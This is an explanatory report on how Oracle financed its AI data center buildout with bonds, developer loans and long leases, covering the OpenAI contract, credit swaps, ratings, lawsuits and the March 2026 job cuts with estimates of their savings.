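# Oracle's debt-financed AI data centers: the March 2026 test and its outcome

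## How Oracle's AI business is built and paid for

Oracle, an American company that grew rich selling database software, has borrowed heavily to fill data centers with chips for artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2026, news outlets reported that it was planning thousands of job cuts and had dropped an expansion of its flagship AI site in Texas. The price of insuring its debt rose that month to match its 2008 record. The other big cloud companies have little debt for their size, so investors came to treat Oracle as the test of whether a company can profit from AI infrastructure built with borrowed money.

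### From databases to rented chips

For most of its history Oracle sold software that customers installed on their own machines, then charged them every year for support. Support revenue has been nearly flat, going from $19.6 billion in the year to May 2024 to $19.8 billion in the year to May 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*.

In 2008, Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder and chairman, called cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power over the internet, "complete gibberish," according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Rides Major Deals With OpenAI, Nvidia to Turn Around Cloud Business* (2025). Oracle changed course after Amazon began pushing cheaper databases on its own cloud customers. Oracle's first cloud, launched in 2012, had limited success. A competing team inside the company, mostly former Amazon staff, preferred an approach called bare metal, in which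 each customer gets whole servers to itself. Their product became Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), the business that rents out computing power.

Oracle pitched bare metal to customers who worried about privacy, but it also suited AI. Training a large model means running thousands of chips as if they were one machine, so AI developers want entire servers with very fast links between them. SemiAnalysis' *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* traces Oracle's skill with such links partly to its purchase of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. OCI first operated at large scale for the video app TikTok. For a time, Bloomberg reported, TikTok's business was larger than the rest of OCI combined, and Oracle was running thousands of Nvidia's AI chips for it before ChatGPT existed. Elon Musk's xAI, Nvidia itself and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, became customers later.

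Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, was hesitant until the big contracts persuaded her, because data centers cost a lot to run and earn thinner margins than software. A software company can serve one more customer at almost no cost, while OCI needs a building, electricity and chips before it can charge customers. In the year to May 2026, cloud infrastructure brought in about $18 billion of Oracle's $67.4 billion in revenue, calculated from the percentages in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026).

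Much of the construction now goes on under the name Stargate. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced it in January 2025 as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX were to provide the initial equity. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. The technology partners were Arm, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI. OpenAI also uses the name for the computing power it rents from Oracle, under a contract reportedly worth about $300 billion. Most of the construction money at those sites has come from developers and their banks, which relied on Oracle's commitment to lease the sites.

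### Who does what at a site

The technology writer Siegler described how the full arrangement works at the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe builds the campus, the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment fund Primary Digital Infrastructure own part of it, and JPMorgan Chase lends the money. Oracle leases the campus for 15 years, and OpenAI rents the chips from Oracle. The plan was for eight buildings at $1.4 billion each, with room for 400,000 Nvidia chips and more than one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

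JPMorgan lent $2.3 billion for the first phase, for which the developers had formed a $3.4 billion joint venture, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project* (2025). The bank completed the funding with a further loan of more than $7 billion, which Gardizy first reported in *JPMorgan to Lend More Than $7 Billion For OpenAI Data Center*.

Banks make such loans to a separate company that exists only to own the site. They look mainly at the cash the project should produce and much less at the developer's own finances, as Foley & Lardner's *Financing the Data Center Boom* explains. That puts the tenant at the center. Messina, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperscaler Data Centers*, list what lenders check: the tenant's creditworthiness, the cash flow from the lease, the tenant's rights to walk away, the developer's record and the building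 contract. (A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centers on the largest scale.)

The construction loan typically lasts three to five years. Once the site is running and the rent is coming in, the developer replaces the loan with cheaper long-term debt, which investors price on the tenant's credit. So even a developer with a 15-year lease has to refinance early in the lease, on terms that depend heavily on how lenders see Oracle at the time. If they have become more worried about Oracle, the developer's borrowing costs can rise even if Oracle has never missed a rent payment.

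### One dollar along the chain

OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle has to use that money to cover electricity, staff, the chips it bought in advance, interest on its own bonds, and rent. The rent goes to the company that owns the building, which uses it to pay the bank interest and principal. Whatever remains goes to that company's owners, including Crusoe and Blue Owl.

If a large customer stops paying, Oracle loses the revenue but still owes the rent and the interest. Oracle warned in its Form 10-K that it could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space" if large customers cannot pay. It could also be left with excess space without any default, because the customer contracts are shorter than the leases. Andrew Chang, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, told Reuters that the customer deals last up to five years and the leases 15 to 19, a mismatch he called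 an "absolutely key risk" (*Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, August 2026). When the customer contracts end, Oracle will need customers willing to take the space at a price that covers the rent. The chips may also be out of date by then, and Oracle bears that loss too if it bought them.

The building's owners and their bank lose money if Oracle stops paying rent. The owners take the first losses, and the bank takes losses once the owners' stake is gone. The bank can then take the building, but it needs to find a new tenant for a very large and specialized facility.

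Before the site opens, the developer bears the risk of cost overruns and delays, so lenders ask for a construction contract with a guaranteed maximum price. Oracle cannot book revenue until the service is available, although it may already be paying for equipment and staff.

Oracle has one way of passing some of this back to its customers, which this report calls customer-funded capacity. The customer supplies its own chips or pays in advance, so Oracle borrows less. Oracle put the prepaid or customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts at $75 billion, according to TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines*. This arrangement helps most with the chips, since a customer who owns them bears the loss in value as they age, but it does not shorten the leases.

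### Bonds, project loans and lease commitments

News reports often run together three kinds of obligation, and they differ in who owes the money.

Oracle is directly liable for the bonds it issues, and the holders have a claim on the whole company, including its software business. Its bonds and other borrowings came to $129.5 billion on 31 May 2026, up from $92.6 billion a year earlier. Some of the bonds it sold in February 2026 run for forty years and pay 6.85 percent interest.

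Project loans are the developers' debts. They include JPMorgan's loans for Abilene and a $38 billion package for sites in Texas and Wisconsin that the developer Vantage is building for Oracle to lease. *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026) reported that about 20 banks lent some $18 billion for a campus in New Mexico, and that Oracle's promise to lease it helped the developers get the money. Another $14 billion is for a site in Michigan. These four financings total nearly $80 billion, none of which counts as Oracle's debt. However, Oracle has guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of one landlord's borrowing, and Ranganathan noted that the Michigan project's funding is explicitly linked to Oracle's credit rating.

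A lease commitment is Oracle's promise to rent a data center for years once it is ready. Until the lease begins, the commitment appears only in a note to the accounts. These commitments rose from $248 billion in November 2025 to $260 billion in May 2026, according to the filing extracts in Hudson Labs' *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet*. Oracle carried only about $38 billion of liabilities in May 2026 for leases that had already begun, so most of its lease obligations were not yet on the balance sheet. Leasing spares Oracle the cost of the buildings, but David Gonzales of the rating agency Moody's pointed out that it also leaves Oracle without buildings to sell or pledge if it needs cash.

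Adding all three together would count many of the same dollars twice, because the developers will repay their banks' project loans with the rent Oracle has promised under its leases.

### The terms in the accounts

*Capital expenditure* is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings. Oracle spent $55.7 billion this way in the year to May 2026, up from $21.2 billion the year before.

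*Free cash flow* is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus capital expenditure. For the same year:

$32.0 billion − $55.7 billion = −$23.7 billion

When the figure is negative, the company must cover the shortfall with savings, borrowing or new shares. Oracle raised far more than the shortfall, mostly by selling bonds, and ended the year with about $20 billion more cash than it started with. A negative figure is normal for a company building something large, and it cannot show whether the project is worth building. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Bloomberg in 2025 that he expected cash flow to be "substantial once they get through this investment phase".

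*Contracted backlog*, or remaining performance obligations (RPO) in accounting terms, is revenue that customers have signed for but Oracle has not yet earned. Oracle reported a backlog of $553 billion in March 2026, which rose to $638 billion by the end of May. It expects to earn 12 percent of the May figure, about $77 billion, within a year and another 68 percent over the following four years. Only the remaining fifth will come later, when Oracle will still owe most of its lease payments. Backlog measures sales rather than profit, because it leaves out what Oracle must spend to deliver the service.

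*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, before interest, overheads and tax. Suppose power, rent and the declining value of the chips took $70 out of every $100 of rental income. The gross margin would be 30 percent, and Oracle would still have to pay its bondholders out of the remaining $30. A business that runs on borrowed money can therefore have a healthy gross margin and still earn a poor return. Oracle does not report the gross margin on AI rentals separately in its accounts.

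*Leverage* is debt divided by yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). Depreciation and amortization are yearly charges for assets wearing out. Ranganathan put Oracle's leverage at about 4.3 based on its reported numbers, compared with less than 1 for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. S&P's estimate for May 2026 was 3.6. Analysts differ over what to count, especially leases, so leverage figures are comparable only if they are calculated the same way.

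### Ratings, default swaps and Oracle's calendar

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. The three that matter here are S&P, Moody's and Fitch, and this is the stretch of their scale that concerns Oracle, with the equivalents from *Investment Grade Rating* and the wording condensed from Fox News' *Standard & Poor's scale of credit ratings*:

| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Class | S&P's description |
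|---|---|---|---|
| A | A2 | Investment grade | Strong capacity to pay, somewhat exposed to a bad economy |
| A- | A3 | Investment grade | Weaker end of A |
| BBB+ | Baa1 | Investment grade | Stronger end of BBB |
| BBB | Baa2 | Investment grade | Adequate capacity to pay, more exposed to a bad economy |
| BBB- | Baa3 | Investment grade | Lowest investment grade |
| BB+ | Ba1 | Junk | Highest speculative grade |
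| BB | Ba2 | Junk | Less vulnerable in the near term, but facing major uncertainties |

"Junk" is the common name for debt that the agencies rate speculative grade. The step from BBB- to BB+, where junk begins, matters more than any other on the scale because many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt. A borrower downgraded to junk, known as a "fallen angel", loses those funds as buyers. In February 2026 Moody's rated Oracle Baa2 and Fitch rated it BBB, both two steps above junk. Oracle says a downgrade could bring higher interest on some of its debt, worse terms on data center leases and demands for collateral.

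Rating agencies change their ratings only occasionally, while credit default swaps are priced every trading day. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. Its price is a yearly percentage of the insured debt, quoted in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). At 200 basis points, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs $200,000 a year. The price rises as investors see a default as more likely.

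Oracle's fiscal year ends on 31 May and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ran from June 2025 to May 2026. The quarters close at the end of August, November, February and May, and Oracle publishes the results some weeks later. The results released on 10 March 2026 therefore cover December to February, the third quarter of fiscal 2026. March falls in the fourth quarter, which Oracle reported in June.

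## From the OpenAI contract to the $50 billion financing plan, September 2025 to February 2026

Between September 2025 and February 2026, Oracle sold $43 billion of bonds and its lease commitments rose by about $150 billion. It needed the money and the buildings to deliver on contracts it had announced in September. On 9 September 2025, Oracle reported a contracted backlog of $455 billion, up 359 percent from a year earlier. Catz, then chief executive, said the company had signed four multi-billion-dollar contracts with three customers in a single quarter.

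The quarter's revenue rose only 12 percent to $14.9 billion, including $3.3 billion from cloud infrastructure, but investors were more interested in the forecast. Oracle expected annual cloud infrastructure revenue to grow from $18 billion in fiscal 2026 to $32 billion, $73 billion, $114 billion and then $144 billion in fiscal 2030, and most of that revenue was already in the backlog. The next day the shares rose more than 42 percent at one point, and for a few hours Ellison was the richest person in the world.

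### The OpenAI contract

Most of the $317 billion in contracts that Oracle added to its backlog during the quarter came from OpenAI, according to the Wall Street Journal's reporting as summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*. OpenAI confirmed that it had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 10 September. The contract begins in 2027 and covers 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, several times the size of the Abilene site.

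The two companies had agreed on the 4.5 gigawatts in July. The Journal then put OpenAI's payments at $30 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. The September figure averages $60 billion a year, more than 40 percent of what Oracle hoped its whole cloud infrastructure business would earn in fiscal 2030. OpenAI's revenue was then about $10 billion a year, TechSpot noted, and it had told investors it did not expect a profit before 2029. To pay Oracle in full, OpenAI would have to grow several times over or keep raising money from investors.

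Two weeks later OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more Stargate sites. Their joint statement, published by SoftBank (2025), put the program at nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Oracle was to develop three of the five sites under the July agreement, according to Fortune (2025).

Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?*, a research note from the week of the results, illustrates how optimists reasoned. Morningstar raised its estimate of Oracle's value from $205 to $330 a share. Its analysts had "a fair degree of confidence" in the five-year forecast because so much of the revenue was under contract, and noted that $144 billion would make OCI about as large as Google's cloud business. They also expected customers to stay because moving data and software between clouds is difficult and expensive.

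In the same note, Morningstar assumed that yearly capital expenditure would climb to $88 billion by fiscal 2030 and that free cash flow would be negative for three years. Its higher valuation depended on Oracle turning the contracts into revenue on schedule. Oracle's answer to the worry that it was building too much was what Catz had told analysts in June: "We don't build unless we've got orders." Waiting for orders protects Oracle against a lack of demand at the outset, but not against a customer that orders more than it can pay for.

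Within a week, *Why OpenAI's $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the 'AI bubble'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the contract had revived fears of a bubble. On 24 September S&P warned that OpenAI could supply more than a third of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028, and that its ability to pay would depend on continued outside funding. The next day the brokerage Rothschild & Co Redburn advised clients to sell. It thought the market was greatly overestimating growth from the AI contracts, and valued the shares at $175. They closed at $291.33 that day, down from $313.83 two days earlier, according to *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), which shareholders filed against Oracle.

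### The bill

OpenAI's payments under the contract begin in 2027, but Oracle had to order chips and commit to buildings well before then. Its spending forecast for fiscal 2026 rose twice in six months, while its revenue forecast for the same year hardly moved:

| Fiscal 2026 | Capital expenditure | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in June 2025 | over $25 billion | over $67 billion |
| Forecast in September and October 2025 | $35 billion | $67 billion |
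| Forecast in December 2025 | about $50 billion | $67 billion |
| Actual result | $55.7 billion | $67.4 billion |

Some of this gap is due to timing, because chips that Oracle installs in the spring earn most of their revenue after the fiscal year ends in May. In December Oracle raised its revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 by $4 billion. The equipment should earn money for several years, so one year's increase is too little to judge whether the extra $15 billion of spending was worthwhile. But the increase was small compared with the spending, which explains why investors who had expected quick returns were disappointed.

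Oracle raised the first large sum on 25 September 2025 by selling $18 billion of bonds, some of which run for 40 years. Investors placed $90 billion of orders. Over the following months, the yield investors demanded on these bonds rose by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* (2026). Bond prices fall when yields rise, so the buyers soon had losses. TwentyFour, which invests in bonds, blamed the fall mainly on uncertainty about how many more bonds Oracle and the other cloud companies would sell.

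Banks were also lending to the developers of Oracle's sites, relying on Oracle's promise to pay rent. They arranged the $38 billion for Texas and Wisconsin that autumn, and lent about $18 billion for the New Mexico campus, which ran into trouble a year later. In the three months to the end of November, Oracle's lease commitments rose from just under $100 billion to $248 billion. Oracle disclosed the figure in a quarterly filing on 11 December, a day after its results, and the research firm CreditSights called it a "bombshell disclosure".

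### Swaps and the December results

Bond investors had started to worry before they knew the size of the leases. In October Lisa Shalett, the chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley's wealth management business, said that the price of Oracle's credit default swaps was the first thing on her screen every morning. She told Fortune that nervousness about Oracle's ability to pay would be an early sign of nervousness about AI spending in general.

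The swaps were still fairly cheap. BondbloX reported that they had reached 73 basis points when Morgan Stanley's credit analysts advised investors to buy them. The analysts projected that Oracle's net adjusted debt would grow from about $100 billion to nearly $290 billion by fiscal 2028. This measure subtracts cash and adds lease obligations, so the figure is much larger than a forecast of bonds alone would be. In November the price reached 80 basis points, the highest in about two years, and one of Oracle's 30-year bonds had lost roughly 8 percent since October, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race*. Bank of America's analysts noted that Oracle's credit risk had increased faster than that of investment-grade companies as a whole.

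Trading in Oracle swaps grew even faster than their price. Investors traded about $9.2 billion of them over the ten weeks to 5 December, compared with $410 million in the same weeks of 2024, according to a Barclays analysis reported by Treasury & Risk. Some buyers were banks hedging construction loans, and others wanted to bet against AI spending in general, so the price no longer reflected only the risk that Oracle would default. In November, the Morgan Stanley analysts said the swaps could top 150 basis points in the near term and could approach 200 if Oracle kept saying so little about how it would raise money.

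On 10 December Oracle published results for the quarter to November. Capital expenditure was about $12 billion, compared with the $8.25 billion analysts expected, and free cash flow was negative $10 billion. Cloud infrastructure revenue grew 68 percent to $4.08 billion but fell just short of estimates. Executives then announced the $50 billion spending forecast. The shares fell 11 percent the next day, the most since January (Ford and King, 2025, *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending*), cutting the company's market value by about $69 billion. The price of swaps rose to about 141 basis points, the highest since April 2009.

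The backlog, however, grew by another $68 billion to $523 billion. Oracle attributed the increase partly to Meta and Nvidia, whose contracts made it slightly less dependent on OpenAI. Profit nearly doubled, but $2.7 billion of it, before tax, was a one-time gain from selling Oracle's stake in the chip designer Ampere.

Doug Kehring, Oracle's principal financial officer, defended the spending on the call with analysts. He said the great majority of it went to equipment that earns revenue, while leases covered the land, buildings and power. Oracle pays nothing on those leases until the landlord delivers a finished data center. As Kehring said, this protects Oracle's cash if construction runs late, but it doesn't reduce what Oracle owes once the building is finished. Mark Murphy, an analyst at JPMorgan, thought investors were partly to blame for their own disappointment because they kept expecting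 new spending to produce revenue faster than it could.

Executives were vaguer about where the money would come from. An analyst asked how much Oracle would need to raise. Clay Magouyrk, one of the two chief executives who had replaced Catz in September, said only that it was less than the $100 billion some analysts had suggested. He and Kehring promised to protect the company's investment-grade rating. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Oracle had pushed back some of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials. Oracle denied it, but the shares fell again, to $189.97.

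### The dispute over Blue Owl

Blue Owl had invested in Oracle's largest American sites, including Abilene and New Mexico, and had raised billions more from lenders. On 17 December the Financial Times reported that it would not back the next one, a $10 billion, one-gigawatt data center for OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan. The newspaper's sources said that talks had stalled. They said that lenders had asked for stricter lease and debt terms because of growing unease about AI spending, including Oracle's, and that these terms made the project less profitable for Blue Owl than its earlier ones. A person familiar with the matter gave Axios much the same reasons and added a concern about delays (*Data center project in Saline hits financing snag*, 2025).

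Oracle and the developer, Related Digital, rejected this account. An Oracle spokesman told Michigan Public that Related Digital had chosen "the best equity partner from a competitive group of options," and that this partner was not Blue Owl. *Developers dispute that financing for Michigan data center project is "in limbo"* (Carmody, 2025) reported that Related Digital called the claim that Blue Owl had walked away "unequivocally false." Blue Owl declined to comment to the Financial Times and gave Michigan Public no comment.

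Everyone agreed that Blue Owl was not investing, but they disagreed over who had turned down whom. The Financial Times and Axios relied on unnamed people, possibly the same ones, while the companies that spoke on the record had an obvious interest in reassuring lenders. Both accounts could also be partly true, if Blue Owl wanted better terms and Related Digital found an investor who would accept the existing ones. Bloomberg's reporting falls between the two accounts. On the day of the dispute, it described the project as "largely moving along as expected". By late January, the investment firm Blackstone was considering lending to the project as well as taking a stake, "even as other investors have balked at the risks", according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle's Michigan Data Center* (2026). Bank of America was trying to raise an initial $14 billion of debt for the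 site.

Speaking to analysts on 5 February, Blue Owl's leaders defended data center investing in general. Asked about credit risk, co-chief executive Marc Lipschultz said that whether AI companies were overvalued mattered less than whether tenants with "some of the largest market caps and best credit ratings in the world" would sign leases of 15 to 20 years. He said they were signing them, and called the leases "iron clad" (Blue Owl Capital, *4Q 2025 Earnings* transcript, 2026). This is a good argument for lending against a lease to Microsoft or Alphabet, but a weaker one for Oracle, whose ratings were only two steps above junk.

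Oracle's shares fell 5.4 percent on the day of the report, to $178.46. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that investors had gotten carried away over the summer and were now making "a healthy correction" for the risks of building so much so quickly.

### The lawsuits

On 14 January 2026, bondholders led by the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan sued Oracle, Ellison, Catz, Oracle's chief accounting officer and 16 banks in a New York state court. The bondholders, who had bought the $18 billion of bonds in September, argue that the sale documents were misleading because they said Oracle "may" need to borrow more when it was already planning to do so. Seven weeks after the sale, the bondholders learned of the $38 billion of loans for Texas and Wisconsin, and the value of their bonds fell. They say that Oracle and the banks are strictly liable under the Securities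 Act of 1933, which means that the bondholders do not have to show that anyone intended to deceive them. Oracle declined to comment, according to Insurance Journal's *Oracle Sued by Bondholders Over Losses Tied to AI Buildout* (2026).

The case depends mainly on the word "may", but also on whose debt the $38 billion is. The bondholders describe it as Oracle returning to the market for more money. The developer is formally the borrower, so Oracle might argue that it borrowed nothing. The bondholders can reply that investors treated the loans as an extra burden on Oracle and priced its bonds accordingly.

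Shareholders sued in federal court in Delaware on 3 February. They accuse Oracle and its executives of assuring investors, between June and December 2025, that higher spending would quickly raise revenue, while hiding the danger to the company's cash flow and credit rating. The claims fall under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, so the shareholders must meet the harder standard of proving that the executives misled them knowingly or recklessly.

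The plaintiffs' own complaint contains material that could help the defense. Catz said publicly in June that the $25 billion spending forecast "may turn out to be understated". In July, S&P and Moody's changed their outlooks on Oracle from stable to negative, both citing weak cash flow and the risk of more debt. Anyone who followed the company could have known of these dangers before the shares peaked in September. But outsiders learned only in December that the lease commitments had jumped to $248 billion.

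Neither suit has established that Oracle did anything wrong. Two Nordic fund managers, SEB Funds and Sparinvest, took over the Delaware case and filed a longer complaint in July 2026. Oracle has until 18 December 2026 to file its last written argument for dismissing the case, according to *Oracle Corporation*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Kessler Topaz.

### The February 2026 financing plan

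On Sunday, 1 February 2026, Oracle told investors it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the calendar year, about half by selling bonds and half by selling shares and securities that convert into shares. It planned one bond sale, early in the year, and did not expect to issue more bonds in 2026.

For the equity half, Oracle sold $5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend for a few years and then turns into ordinary shares. It also authorized the sale of up to $20 billion of new ordinary shares, little by little at the market price. Oracle never has to repay money it raises by selling shares, so bondholders have more protection if the AI business disappoints. However, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company.

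Oracle's sale of $25 billion of bonds in early 2026 relieved bondholders. Its debt had been "trading like junk" for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). Orders peaked at about $129 billion, beating the record Meta had set in October 2025. The new ten-year bond yielded 145 basis points more than US government debt, compared with about 175 for Oracle's existing ten-year bonds before the announcement.

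Bank of America's analysts wrote that Oracle had reduced "the key risk going into 2026", which was uncertainty about how much the big cloud companies would borrow. Meta's bonds also rose slightly. But heavy demand at the sale is weak evidence of lasting confidence. Investors ordered about five dollars of bonds for every dollar on sale in February, as they had in September, and the September bonds lost value within weeks. Oracle was also still paying far more than its rating would suggest. The average company rated around BBB paid about 95 basis points over government debt, according to TwentyFour Asset Management.

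The promise covered only Oracle's own bonds, so developers could still borrow against Oracle's leases, as Related Digital was trying to do in Michigan. It also expired at the end of December 2026, halfway through Oracle's fiscal 2027. Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026) said the thing to watch was whether $50 billion would be enough.

The rating agencies welcomed the plan but were still not optimistic. Fitch confirmed its BBB rating. Moody's kept its Baa2 rating and its negative outlook, meaning it thought a downgrade more likely than an upgrade. S&P also kept a negative outlook. Moody's wrote that month that other cloud companies were building AI data centers, but none was "as leveraged or cash flow negative as Oracle". It had used almost the same words in July 2025. The new shares had eased the pressure on the rating, but Oracle would still spend more cash than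 it brought in.

Shareholders were less pleased than bondholders. The stock was up about 2 percent on Monday morning. But over the weekend the Wall Street Journal had reported that Nvidia might back away from a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, and at noon Oracle posted on X that this had "zero impact" on its own dealings with OpenAI. It added that it remained "highly confident" in OpenAI's ability to raise money and meet its commitments. The post reminded investors how much depended on OpenAI, and the shares closed down 2.5 percent. They fell further on Tuesday, to less than half of their September high (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2026, *Oracle defused 'the key risk going into 2026,' BofA argues*). At that price, Oracle would have to issue more than twice as many new shares to raise $20 billion as at the September high.

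## March 2026: job cuts and what they could save

Oracle's February plan was to raise money, but by March the company was also preparing to spend less on staff. *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch* (Ford, Bloomberg, 5 March 2026) reported that Oracle planned to cut thousands of jobs across its divisions, possibly starting that month. The cuts would go further than Oracle's routine layoffs, and some would fall on types of work for which Oracle expected to need fewer people because of AI.

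That week Oracle had also told employees that it would review many of the open jobs in its cloud division. In practice this slowed or froze hiring there, according to a Reuters summary, Babu's *Oracle plans thousands of job cuts as data center costs rise*. Oracle declined to comment. The Week's *AI bill comes due* (2026) noted that Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the scope of the cuts could still change. It added that analysts did not expect the AI spending to pay off in cash until around 2030.

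Fortune (2026) noted on the eve of the March results that Oracle had already disclosed a fiscal 2026 restructuring plan that could cost up to $1.6 billion, mostly in severance. Bloomberg newly reported that a larger round of job cuts was coming because Oracle was short of cash.

### Where the figure of 30,000 came from

Bloomberg put the job cuts in the thousands, but much of the coverage gave a higher figure. FOX 13 Seattle's *Oracle expected to slash thousands of jobs* (2026) reported that Oracle might cut 20,000 to 30,000 positions, or 12 to 18 percent of its roughly 162,000 employees. It credited this figure to the trade magazine CIO and gave Bloomberg's timing in the next sentence, so readers could easily mistake the two reports for one.

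CIO's number came from a January research note by the investment bank TD Cowen, written more than a month before Bloomberg's story. The bank found that shareholders and lenders were asking how Oracle would pay for its data centers. It estimated that the OpenAI contract alone would require $156 billion of capital spending. Ways to ease the strain included cutting up to 30,000 jobs and selling Cerner, the health-records company Oracle bought in 2022, according to a Register report quoted in Slashdot's *Oracle May Slash Up To 30,000 Jobs*.

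Accounts of TD Cowen's note differ on how much the analysts knew. The Register wrote that Oracle "could" make the cuts, which suggests the analysts were describing an option. BenefitsPRO (2026) wrote that Oracle was evaluating the cuts, which suggests some knowledge of a plan. On the March earnings call, Oracle executives neither confirmed nor denied any layoffs.

Once the layoffs began, some outlets reported TD Cowen's estimate as the actual number of job cuts. SentiSense's *Oracle Cuts Thousands of Jobs Amid AI Spending Push* (2026) stated that between 20,000 and 30,000 people had received termination emails on 31 March, and Constellation Research wrote that Oracle had cut that many jobs. Neither had a count from Oracle, and TD Cowen had made its estimate in January, before the layoffs.

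### What Oracle did

On 31 March employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries received an email from "Oracle Leadership" at about 6 a.m. local time, telling them that Oracle had eliminated their roles and that this was their last working day. Oracle cut off their access to company systems immediately, and neither their managers nor the personnel department had warned them, according to The Next Web (2026). heise online's *Oracle apparently starts layoff wave* (2026) reported that former employees on LinkedIn named Oracle Health, sales, cloud, customer success and the business-software unit NetSuite among the divisions affected.

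Oracle did not say how many people it had laid off. CNBC's two sources said thousands. Some employees suspected as many as 10,000, according to internal chat messages reported by Newser (2026). The only official number that day came from Oracle's notice to Washington state that it would lay off 491 people there, effective 1 June, according to Reuters' *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* (2026).

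The accounts give a better idea of the scale. In its filing for the quarter to February, Oracle raised the maximum cost of its restructuring plan to $2.1 billion. Its charges by quarter come from Oracle's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the annual report and Value the Markets' *Oracle Q3 Revenue Surges 22% Amid Strong Cloud Growth* (2026), with the second and fourth figures calculated by subtraction:

| Quarter | Restructuring charge |
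|---|---|
| June to August 2025 | $402 million |
| September to November 2025 | $406 million |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | $153 million |
| March to May 2026 | $818 million |

The total was $1.78 billion, six times the charge for fiscal 2025. Oracle was therefore already cutting many jobs in the summer of 2025, mostly paused over the winter, and made its biggest round of cuts in the spring.

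On 31 May 2026 Oracle had about 141,000 full-time employees, 21,000 fewer than a year earlier. The headline *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (Moon, 2026) treats this drop as the number of layoffs, but it is a net change that also reflects hiring, resignations and retirements. The 141,000 may include some people who had received the March email, since the layoffs in Washington state took effect the day after the count.

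The spring quarter accounted for 46 percent of the year's restructuring charges. If severance cost about the same per person all year, and if layoffs explain most of the fall in headcount, Oracle cut roughly 10,000 jobs that spring. Both assumptions are shaky. Severance, for example, varies widely between countries. The estimate is close to what employees suspected and well below TD Cowen's range, while the fall in headcount over the whole year was just inside that range.

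### What the cuts could save

Oracle does not publish the cost of an average job, but its annual report allows a rough estimate. It spent $10.3 billion on research and development in fiscal 2026 and had 43,000 people doing that work at the end of the year:

$10.3 billion ÷ 43,000 = about $240,000 per job

This figure is probably too high for the average job that Oracle cut. Research budgets cover more than salaries, part of the pay is in shares, which cost the company no cash, and about two-thirds of Oracle's employees work outside the United States. The figure is lower for the services division, which helps customers install and use Oracle's products. That division cost $1.1 billion to run in the summer quarter of 2025. At that rate, it costs about $130,000 a year for each of its 34,000 employees.

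The net fall of 21,000 is a reasonable number of jobs to use here, because Oracle also saves the pay of people who leave and are not replaced. Using the higher cost:

21,000 × $240,000 = $5.0 billion a year

$5.0 billion − $2.1 billion of severance = $2.9 billion in the first full year

The table repeats the calculation using the lower cost and TD Cowen's upper figure of 30,000 jobs. Severance is $100,000 per job throughout ($2.1 billion divided by 21,000 jobs). The last two columns compare the yearly saving, before severance, with Oracle's forecast of $50 billion in capital expenditure and with the $4.6 billion of interest it recorded in fiscal 2026.

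| Jobs | Cost per job | Yearly saving | First year, after severance | Share of capital expenditure | Share of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | $130,000 | $2.7 billion | $0.6 billion | 5% | 59% |
| 21,000 | $240,000 | $5.0 billion | $2.9 billion | 10% | 110% |
| 30,000 | $240,000 | $7.2 billion | $4.2 billion | 14% | 157% |

TD Cowen expected more, estimating that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs would generate $8 billion to $10 billion in cash, or $333,000 to $400,000 per job. That is hard to reconcile with Oracle's accounts unless the bank included other savings or counted savings over more than one year.

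None of these savings from job cuts could pay for the data centers. The saving in the middle row would cover about a fifth of the $23.7 billion shortfall in Oracle's free cash flow for fiscal 2026.

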